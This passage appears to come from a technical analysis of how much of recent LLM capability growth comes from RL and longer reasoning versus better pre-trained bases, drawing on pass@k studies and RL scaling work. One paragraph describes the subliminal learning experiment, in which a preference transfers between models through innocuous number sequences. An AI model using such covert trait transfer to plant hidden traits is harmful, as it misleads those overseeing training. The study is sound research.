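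From GPT-4o to o1, the AECI rises by 15.5 points while the loss stays the same. From o1 to o3, the AECI rises by another 6.5 points and the loss falls by 0.002, which means the base gave the correct next token about 0.2% more probability on average. A better base, as measured by loss, therefore explains almost none of the 22-point gain. The size of the second gain is less certain, because it is only 3 points on one version of Epoch AI's own index.

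For GPT-4.5, OpenAI instead pre-trained a larger network and gave it ordinary chat post-training, without the RL used to make reasoning models. Its loss is 0.028 below GPT-4o's, and its AECI is 10 points higher. Post-training methods also changed in the nine months between the two models, so the better base may account for less than the full 10 points. Even if it accounts for all 10, reasoning training on the old base added more than twice as much.

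Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. The comparison does not show how much a larger base and reasoning training would have gained together. Calculating that gain, and the interaction between the two changes, would require a model with GPT-4.5's base and o3's later training, which OpenAI is not known to have released.

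### Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's three Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their loss stays at 0.279, but the AECI rises by 2.9 points from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.6, the informal name for an upgrade that Anthropic also sold as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rises another 7.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an optional long chain of thought. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration, so the second gain probably includes some benefit from longer thinking.

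The first step is a gain of only 2.9 points, so it matters how the index is calculated. In a comment on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread about Kaplan's post, a reader points out that Anthropic's documentation lists an AECI of 177.1 for Claude Mythos 5.2, while the post lists 179.4 for the closely related Fable 5.2. The reader suggests that Anthropic may have weighted the benchmarks differently. If a different weighting can move a score by more than two points, a gain of 2.9 is weak evidence unless both scores come from the same calculation. The two scores behind the 2.9-point gain do, since they come from one chart.

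The configurations also make it risky to compare OpenAI's 22-point gain with Anthropic's 10.5-point gain. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models as the public could use them, and a company can choose better settings for its own models than for a competitor's. The difference therefore does not show that OpenAI's later training was twice as effective. The gains also cover different periods, and o3 came out two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

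### How outsiders recognise a shared base

All of these comparisons assume that the models share a base, but equal loss does not prove that they do. Two networks of different designs, trained on different text, can predict a particular set of documents equally well. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses but probably different bases. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 splits text with a tokenizer called cl100k, while GPT-4o uses a newer one called o200k. A network's input and output layers have one entry for each token in its vocabulary, so a company that changes tokenizer normally trains a new base.

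A shared tokenizer is much weaker evidence that two models have the same base. OpenAI has used o200k or a close variant for most of its models since GPT-4o, including the downloadable gpt-oss models, which are different networks. An analyst can use tokenizers to reject a proposed match, but rarely to confirm one.

A precisely measured difference in loss can be evidence that two models have different bases. The same weights give the same loss on the same text, apart from tiny numerical errors. If OpenAI measured every model in the same way, o3's 0.902 suggests that its base had received at least some training that GPT-4o's had not.

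In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, written before GPT-5 was released, the forecasting group AI Futures Project relied mainly on knowledge cutoffs and prices to infer which models shared a base. A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model has seen little or no training text. The group considered it very unlikely that two models with different cutoffs shared a base, because it did not think post-training could move the date. Similar prices suggest similar size, because larger networks cost more to run. From this evidence, the group guessed that o1 came from GPT-4o, and that the o3 released in April 2025 came from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released two days earlier.

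The second guess changes what the comparison with GPT-4o measures. There is also a confusion over names, because OpenAI used "o3" for two models. It announced the first in December 2024 and released the second to the public in April. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, confirmed that they were different models. AI Futures Project estimates that the December model used about a hundred times more computing per task on those tests. It thinks the December model did come from GPT-4o, so an analyst who combined that model's scores with the April model's base would be mixing data from two different models.

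Neither cutoffs nor prices are reliable on their own. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% and said that the model had not changed, so a fivefold difference in price can arise without any difference in size. GPT-4.5's output price was about 15 times that of GPT-4o. AI Futures Project used this ratio to estimate GPT-4.5's size, but settled on only about five times that of GPT-4o, partly because it suspected that OpenAI was charging extra to discourage use.

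A later knowledge cutoff does not always mean a new base, as GPT-4.1 shows. Michelle Pokrass, who worked on the model at OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview that the standard-sized GPT-4.1 combined new mid-training and post-training with an older pre-trained model. She did not name the older model in that answer, but GPT-4o is the obvious candidate. Because GPT-4.1's knowledge runs to June 2024, eight months later than GPT-4o's, a strict reading of the rule would wrongly class it as having a new base.

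A laboratory experiment supports that reading. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model often developed the same preference, although the sequences contained no mention of an animal. The preference generally transferred only when both models had started from the same weights. It transferred between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in both directions, which is evidence, independent of OpenAI's statements, that the two have a common origin. The experiment does not measure how much further training GPT-4.1 received.

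It is even harder to tell which Claude models share a base, because there is less evidence. All three Sonnets sold at the same price and have the same loss, but Anthropic gives a training cutoff of April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and November 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic may have continued training the old base on newer text, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-4.1, or it may have pre-trained a new base that performed equally well. In the thread on Lifland's page, another reader takes Kaplan's graph to confirm that Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from one pre-training run. 机器之心 lists the same loss, 0.250, for Mythos Preview and Fable 5, but equal loss only makes a common run plausible.

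### Whether the GPT-5 series still used GPT-4o's base

In November 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a new, widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o. Many readers took this to mean that every OpenAI flagship up to the GPT-5 series used GPT-4o's base. If they are right, a same-base comparison could cover about a year and a half of OpenAI's progress, and nearly all of that progress would have come from stages after pre-training.

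The small change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 fits this account. GPT-5.2's loss is also well above GPT-4.5's, which counts against AI Futures Project's rival guess that GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5, or a new base of similar size, with reasoning training added.

However, SemiAnalysis's statement is narrower than the conclusion readers drew from it. OpenAI could have pre-trained a new network of about GPT-4o's size without what SemiAnalysis would call a full-scale run for a new frontier model. GPT-4.5 was a new and larger base that OpenAI offered to customers for a few months, so whether the claim is true also depends on what counts as wide deployment.

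The knowledge cutoffs give some reason to suspect a new base. GPT-4o's is October 2023, GPT-5's is the end of September 2024, and GPT-5.2's is August 2025. Repeated mid-training could explain these dates, as it apparently does for GPT-4.1, but this is less plausible for longer gaps, such as the almost two years between the cutoffs of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. OpenAI also had time to train a new base, since GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o.

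GPT-5 with little or no reasoning scores close to the older models on some tests. Supporters of the shared-base account cite this, but it is weak evidence because a company replacing its base might aim for the same performance at a lower running cost, and would then get similar scores from different weights. OpenAI launched GPT-5 at half of GPT-4o's price for input text and the same price for output, which is consistent with either a shared base or a new one.

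There is good evidence that o1 shares a base with GPT-4o. The released o3 probably shares GPT-4o's pre-training run but had extra mid-training. Whether GPT-5 and its successors also share that base is an open question. An analyst can still use their losses to argue that the bases had become little better at predicting OpenAI's code. But if one of those bases was new and cheaper to run, pre-training also contributed in a way that loss does not measure, because OpenAI could run more RL attempts during training and generate longer answers afterwards on the same budget.

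### What else the 22 points contain

Lorica reasonably concludes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from RL, but the comparison cannot separate RL from everything else that changed after pre-training. OpenAI had already turned GPT-4o into a chat model with instruction tuning and RL from human preferences, which AI Futures Project guesses took less than 5% of the computing used to train such models. The 22-point difference therefore measures reasoning training against ordinary post-training, not the total effect of RL. The R1-Zero comparison differs because it starts from a base model that had no RL.

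Mid-training may account for a large part of the gain on some abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o, 54.6% for GPT-4.1 and 69.1% for o3. If o3 was built on GPT-4.1, 21.4 of the 35.9 points between GPT-4o and o3 would have come from mid-training and ordinary post-training, before reasoning training began. An analyst who assumed that o3 was built directly on GPT-4o would attribute all 35.9 points to reasoning training.

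AI Futures Project believes that OpenAI's reasoning stage combined RL on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality solutions. It thinks OpenAI's strongest models may have produced some of these solutions with compute-intensive methods, such as taking the most common answer from a thousand attempts. A model trained on such solutions learns to reach answers in one attempt that previously took many.

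Distillation is especially hard to rule out for smaller models. Anthropic has published alignment results for Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 together, and 机器之心 says the four went through post-training as one group. A commenter on Lifland's page infers that Anthropic trained each of them by RL rather than distilling the smaller ones from the larger, but concedes that all four could be distilled from a still larger model. This matters for attribution because a distilled Haiku could improve without any change to its own base or any RL of its own.

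OpenAI (2025) reported that, from o1 to o3, it increased both RL training compute and the amount of reasoning at inference by about a factor of ten, and used RL to teach o3 when and how to use tools. It also reported that o3 outperformed o1 at equal cost and latency, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

Access to tools can change a score about as much as a new model does. On the 2025 AIME, o1 solved 79.2% of the problems without tools, while o3 solved 88.9% without tools and 98.4% with a Python interpreter. Comparing o1 without Python to o3 with it would show a gain of 19.2 points, almost half of which came from the interpreter.

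## Separating the gain from RL training from the gain from longer thinking

A reasoning model differs from the model it came from in its weights, which RL has changed, and in writing far more tokens before it answers. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 reflects both changes. An analyst can try to separate their effects by comparing the two models at the same number of tokens, so that any remaining difference comes from training.

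### Scores at equal numbers of tokens

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* builds on a comparison of this kind that he first published in October 2025. Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, took the data from Epoch AI's tests of two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the reasoning model, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet stands in for its starting point.

The analyst plots each run's score against the average number of tokens the model wrote, using a logarithmic axis for tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has several points on the plot, one for each limit on thinking, and they lie close to a straight line. The analyst then extends this line left to the number of tokens that Claude 3.6 Sonnet used. The line's height there is an estimate of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score if it wrote no more than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The gap between that estimate and Claude 3.6 Sonnet's actual score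 is the gain from training with token use held equal. The rest of the improvement, from that estimate to the score of the longest run, is the gain from longer thinking.

On MATH level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems, the gap was about 6 percentage points. Chains of thought about 30 times longer added another 28 points. Two other tests gave similar results.

| Test | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer thinking | Longer thinking's share |
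|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The line for MATH level 5 rises by about 19 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The 6-point gain from training is therefore about the same as the gain from doubling the number of tokens.

The exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern. Scores can't follow a straight line all the way to 0% or 100%, and the older model's score on the mock AIME is close to 0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score was 58%, which implies that the older model scored about 9%. In log-odds, the gain at equal tokens is about 16% of the total, twice its share in percentage points. Ord also considered S-shaped curves, and the gain from training was still much smaller than the gain from longer thinking.

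The result also depends on the two models sharing a base, which is uncertain because their training cutoffs differ. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an improved base, some of the 6 points would come from the base and even fewer from RL. As with GPT-4o and o3, the comparison also measures reasoning training against ordinary post-training, not against no post-training.

### Epoch AI's compute-equivalent gain

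Epoch AI had already analysed the same two Claude models and found a larger contribution from training. Its roughly tenfold compute-equivalent gain for early reasoning models is the central value of estimates from the same three tests and several pairs of models, which ranged from 1 (no gain) to 100. On GPQA Diamond, for example, GPT-4o would have needed roughly 9 times more pre-training compute to match o1.

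Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking without changing its weights, and Epoch AI used this to split the gain. It counted the improvement from Claude 3.6 to Claude 3.7 with thinking off as the effect of training, and the further improvement with thinking on as the effect of longer thinking. The two effects were roughly equal. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 for each.

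Part of the disagreement with Ord is about how to treat the longer answers that the newer model writes even with thinking off. In that setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as the older model. Epoch AI attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to training, while Ord attributes it to longer thinking. On the mock AIME, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% with thinking off, about 13 points more than the older model, but by Ord's line only about 4 of those points come from training. Ord's comparison is better for measuring what training adds when answers use the same number of tokens, while Epoch AI's shows what a user gets from the new model with extended thinking off.

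The total gain depends on the token budget as well. Extended thinking multiplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by another 10 to 20, and larger budgets tended to give larger gains. With a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens, the compute-equivalent gain was four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Some uses may gain almost nothing, as OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. An estimate of the gain from "reasoning" therefore means little without the test and the token limit.

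Epoch AI warns that the curve it fitted to non-reasoning models may understate the gain. Newer models in a family have better pre-training algorithms as well as more compute, but the curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. This makes extra compute look more effective than it is, so the curve underestimates how much a non-reasoning model would need to match the reasoning model. Epoch AI also had few models to fit, and some of them may have been trained on the test problems. The estimates are good evidence of a large improvement on mathematics and science tests, but they are too rough to show how much of it came from training.

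### Why the two gains overlap

Both methods measure how much a model gains from longer thinking after it has had reasoning training. To measure the gain without that training, an analyst would also have to give the older model about 30 times more tokens. The table shows the gains on MATH level 5 over the older model's ordinary score.

| | Ordinary length | About 30 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0 | unknown |
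| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6 | +34 |

If the unknown gain is 28 points, training and longer thinking work independently, and training accounts for 6 of the 34 points, or 18%. If it is zero, the model gains the 28 points only when it has both reasoning training and the extra tokens. The Shapley split then gives training half of the 28 points plus its own 6, or 20 points in total (59%). By the same calculation, training's share is between 38% and 69% on GPQA Diamond and between 8% and 54% on the mock AIME. Ord's figures are the lower end of each range.

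The unknown gain is probably well below 28 points, because models learn to use a long chain of thought largely through RL. DeepSeek set no target length for R1-Zero, but the model's average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during RL. An ordinary chat model has not had this training and usually stops soon after it reaches an answer. The gain could still be above zero, because a user could use the extra tokens to generate 30 separate answers and take the most common one.

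Scores eventually stop rising as a model writes more, and RL may also change the level at which they stop. If RL raises that level, the trained model can solve problems that the older one would not solve at any length. A comparison at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens cannot detect this, because neither model has reached its limit.

Ord's conclusion still holds as a finding about cost. On these three tests, reasoning training without longer answers added only 4 to 9 points, and users had to pay for many more tokens per answer to get the rest of the gain. This is true however an analyst divides the credit between RL and longer thinking. RL may still have been a major cause of the improvement, and Ord suggests that making longer chains of thought possible may be RL's most important legacy in language models.

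The small gain at equal tokens was also measured on just one early reasoning model. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. If these two reductions multiply, the tokens needed for a given score fell about ninefold in two generations, so the later models did not improve only by writing more. RL may not explain the whole reduction, since o3 probably had extra mid-training and GPT-5 may have had a new base model.

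### How much computing RL uses

How much further developers can scale up RL depends partly on the share of training compute it already uses, and they rarely publish that share. R1-Zero's RL used little compute compared with its pre-training, and Epoch AI thinks the early reasoning models it studied most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3 but has not published how much o1 used. In Ord's illustration, if o1's RL added 1% to the compute used for pre-training, o3's would have added 10%. Total training compute would then have grown from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, an increase of only 9%.

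By July 2025, xAI had apparently gone much further. A chart in its launch video for Grok 4 showed about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close. In SemiAnalysis's estimates for late 2026, post-training and RL take up far more of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute than pre-training does, which suggests that both companies have since passed it. But those estimates cover everything the companies run, so they do not show RL's share of the compute used to train any particular model.

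If RL takes $r$ times as much compute as pre-training, ten times more RL multiplies the total by $(1+10r)/(1+r)$.

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 1.33 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |

Increasing RL added little to the total training budget while RL was a small part of it. Once RL takes as much of the budget as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL requires several times the whole previous budget.

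### What RL returns for its computing

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and span a roughly 100-fold increase. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. In a later chart, from the launch of o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raised accuracy by about 16 points, compared with 30 for a tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord concludes that ten times more RL compute has about the same effect as three times more inference compute, and that 10,000 times more RL compute has the effect of 100 times more inference compute.

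Ord then compares RL with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching the gain from one such step would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, which by Ord's exchange rate equals a millionfold increase in RL compute. He estimates that by November 2025 companies had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Because RL would start from a much larger base, the next millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

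The exchange rate holds only for a limited range, and it comes mainly from one mathematics test and the steep middle part of the curves. Taken literally, it implies that a model with a ten-thousandth of the RL training could catch up by writing 100 times as much, which is impossible if the model's scores level off before then. The chart of RL compute probably also mixes the gain from training with the gain from longer thinking. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, its later points reflect both longer answers and better weights.

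Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) offers an explanation for RL's poor returns. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from one token. For most of pre-training, though, the model can already predict much of the text, so each token contains only about 3 bits that are new to it. Ord checks this against rough figures for GPT-4. Its roughly $10^{12}$ parameters can hold about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and OpenAI trained it on about $10^{13}$ tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

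In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets one result for a whole attempt. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result contains

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for early reasoning models, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. For a software task that takes a million tokens, it gets at most a millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than in pre-training.

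These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord gives several reasons to treat them with caution. The model may not absorb all the information in its training text, and a reward that gives partial credit can contain more than one bit. Some information is also far more useful than the rest. It is nearly always useful to know whether a solution worked, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of very little use. A few well-chosen bits can make a large difference, since picking the best of 1,000 approaches takes only 10 bits. This may partly explain why R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME from so little RL.

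The RL curve becomes less steep only if RL gets less efficient as training continues, as it does when attempts get longer. A low rate of information doesn't explain the difference in slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pre-training for the same gain, its curve would start further to the right on a logarithmic axis but rise just as fast. If the length of an attempt instead grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope. A developer could avoid some of this loss by limiting the length of attempts.

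Ord suspects that the main drawback of learning from so little information is that RL makes a model much better at the tasks in its training but adds little elsewhere. R1-Zero fits this description, since it gained less than two points on MMLU. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improved on about 90% of benchmarks fits less well, although most benchmarks consist of checkable problems, which suit RL.

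In a controlled experiment, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*) used RL to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Whether the gains extend beyond mathematics therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the RL.

### Fitted curves for RL

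Ord had to work from charts that OpenAI had published, mostly without figures for compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns to RL directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most of them they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which they held back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem, and they recorded the proportion that succeeded. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

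$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the success rate after an amount $C$ of RL compute, $R_0$ is the rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The model has made half of the possible gain when $C$ equals $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model with $R_0$ = 20%, $A$ = 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,000 GPU-hours and $B$ = 1 reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. Tripling the compute therefore adds 10 points the first time and only 6 the second time.

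Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Both runs used ScaleRL, a recipe the team had assembled from existing methods.

Different recipes had different ceilings. Calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. A training system that left chips idle less often reached nearly the same ceiling with much less compute. Because the same number of GPU-hours can produce quite different gains, GPU-hours are a poor measure of how much a model has learned from RL.

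The gain from RL also depends on the base model and on how long the model is allowed to think. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers these experiments, reports that the larger model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL compute. Allowing longer answers during training raised the performance the model could eventually reach but slowed progress at first. An analyst who varies only the amount of RL would miss both effects.

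Each curve describes one model trained on one set of data, so a ceiling in these experiments is not a limit on RL in general. The successful predictions also extend only two to three times beyond the data used to make them. Cheng and colleagues found that a curve that levels off and a straight line on a logarithmic axis can both fit the results. Their predictions were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but were more variable in coding and planning. These ranges are far too short to test Ord's claim about a millionfold increase.

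### Why a share of compute is not a share of the gain

Developers increased RL compute quickly, but RL's share of training compute is not a reliable estimate of its share of progress, because the same RL run can produce very different gains on different benchmarks. R1-Zero's RL run added 62 points on the AIME but less than two on MMLU.

The compute needed for a given gain also depends on how much RL the model has already had. Ord estimates that every tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16 points on the AIME. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute increases total training compute by 9%, while raising it from 10% to 100% increases the total by 82%. The estimated gain is the same, but the second step takes ten times as much extra compute.

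Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI concentrated on post-training for GPT-5, and that new methods allowed the model to outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute. This comparison counts only the final training run, but developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

Counting only the final run also leaves out RL that a developer performed on other models. RL's share of training compute would be zero for the Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions, even though R1 was trained with RL.

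In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, and some took considerably fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The models below that threshold include some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL.

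The word "most" means that the strongest models may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models, suspects that the Mythos and Fable models took more than $10^{26}$ operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Anthropic also didn't say how the total divides between pre-training and RL, but the figure still sets an upper limit on RL for the models below it. Ord cites about $10^{25}$ operations for the pre-training behind OpenAI's early reasoning models. A Claude model below $10^{26}$ therefore used less than ten times that amount for all of its training, so its RL cannot have used anywhere near a million times as much compute as o3's pre-training.

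McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan goes further, crediting algorithms with most of the growth in ability, so that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's ability than pre-training loss. Ord's estimate of what further RL would require assumes that methods stay the same, but they changed. Anthropic's AECI rose 38.9 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (140.5) to Fable 5.2 (179.4), more than the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3.

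In his explanation, Kaplan does not say how much of the algorithmic progress was in pre-training and how much in RL. He also thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Much of that work happens outside the final training run, so a count of the run's operations does not include it.

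## Testing whether RL added an ability or drew it out of the base

RL raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to more than 70%. The base model already solved some of these problems, so RL may only have made its occasional successes regular. Researchers call this amplification, or sharpening. The alternative explanation is expansion, in which RL enables the model to find solutions that the base model could not have produced.

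Comparing a base model with its RL-trained version measures how much RL improved performance, but not whether RL added an ability or drew it out of the base. If the base solves a problem in 2% of attempts and the RL-trained version solves it in 80%, the gain is 78 percentage points in both cases. If RL only amplifies existing abilities, pre-training supplied the solution and RL made it reliable. The base then limits what further RL can achieve, and progress eventually requires better bases. If RL can add abilities, developers could keep improving an old base with more RL.

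### Pass@k

To tell the two apart, analysts give both models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time fails 128 times in a row with probability $0.98^{128}$, or about 8%. Its pass@128 is therefore about 92%.

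In practice, the analyst doesn't know $p$, only that $c$ of $n$ attempts were correct. Using $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. The unbiased estimator takes every possible set of $k$ attempts from the $n$ and calculates what share of the sets contain a correct answer:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 252 possible sets of five attempts, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. Estimated pass@5 is therefore $1-56/252$, or 78%, whereas the simpler formula gives 67%. The analyst averages these estimates over all the problems.

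Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@$k$ at large $k$. A model that succeeds 2% of the time on every problem has a pass@128 of 92%. A model that succeeds 4% of the time on half the problems and never on the others has the same pass@1, but its pass@128 is about 50%.

### Base models that overtake their RL-trained versions

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each base model with versions of it that other teams had trained by RL. For mathematics, they allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on the larger tests and up to 1,024 on the smaller ones, such as the AIME. They also tested programming and problems that include images.

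The RL-trained models were ahead at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL themselves. The table shows its scores on 821 competition problems held out of training.

| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
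|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, but the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by 5 percentage points. The base and RL-trained models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. One RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

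A model trained instead on R1's worked solutions outperformed its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while RL as then practised could not. They left open whether longer training, better exploration or interaction with an environment would change this.

### Why RL has trouble with problems the base never solves

Most of these experiments used an RL algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

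$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive $\hat A_i$ makes attempts like attempt $i$ more likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing about that problem from the rewards. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16.

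RL can still reach such problems indirectly. Practice on easier problems may raise the chance of success on harder ones until some attempts succeed, and a developer can also reward partial progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the exact quotation earned a reward, a model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing it made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned. They report that a reward for getting closer can teach a behaviour that the base model almost never produces.

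In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) overcame the obstacle by adding a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve within 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RL. Across five starting models, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while the taught models gained an average of 9.8 points. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, the taught version solved 226.

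Those 226 can't be credited to RL alone, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas. The main comparison doesn't include a model that was taught without RL. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt. If the starting models often ran out of tokens or gave answers in the wrong format, part of the gain came from fixing those problems.

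### ProRL and the re-tests of 2026

In May 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues published ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), the best-known challenge to Yue and colleagues. They argued that RL does expand what a model can solve if training lasts long enough and the tasks are varied enough. A later version of their model went through 3,000 training steps, compared with 450 in Yue and colleagues' longest reported run.

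In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) re-tested a ProRL model on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each and a limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt. The model's pass@1 was 11.4 points higher than its starting model's, but its pass@128 was 2.1 points lower. This counts against ProRL's claim, at least for this model on competition mathematics.

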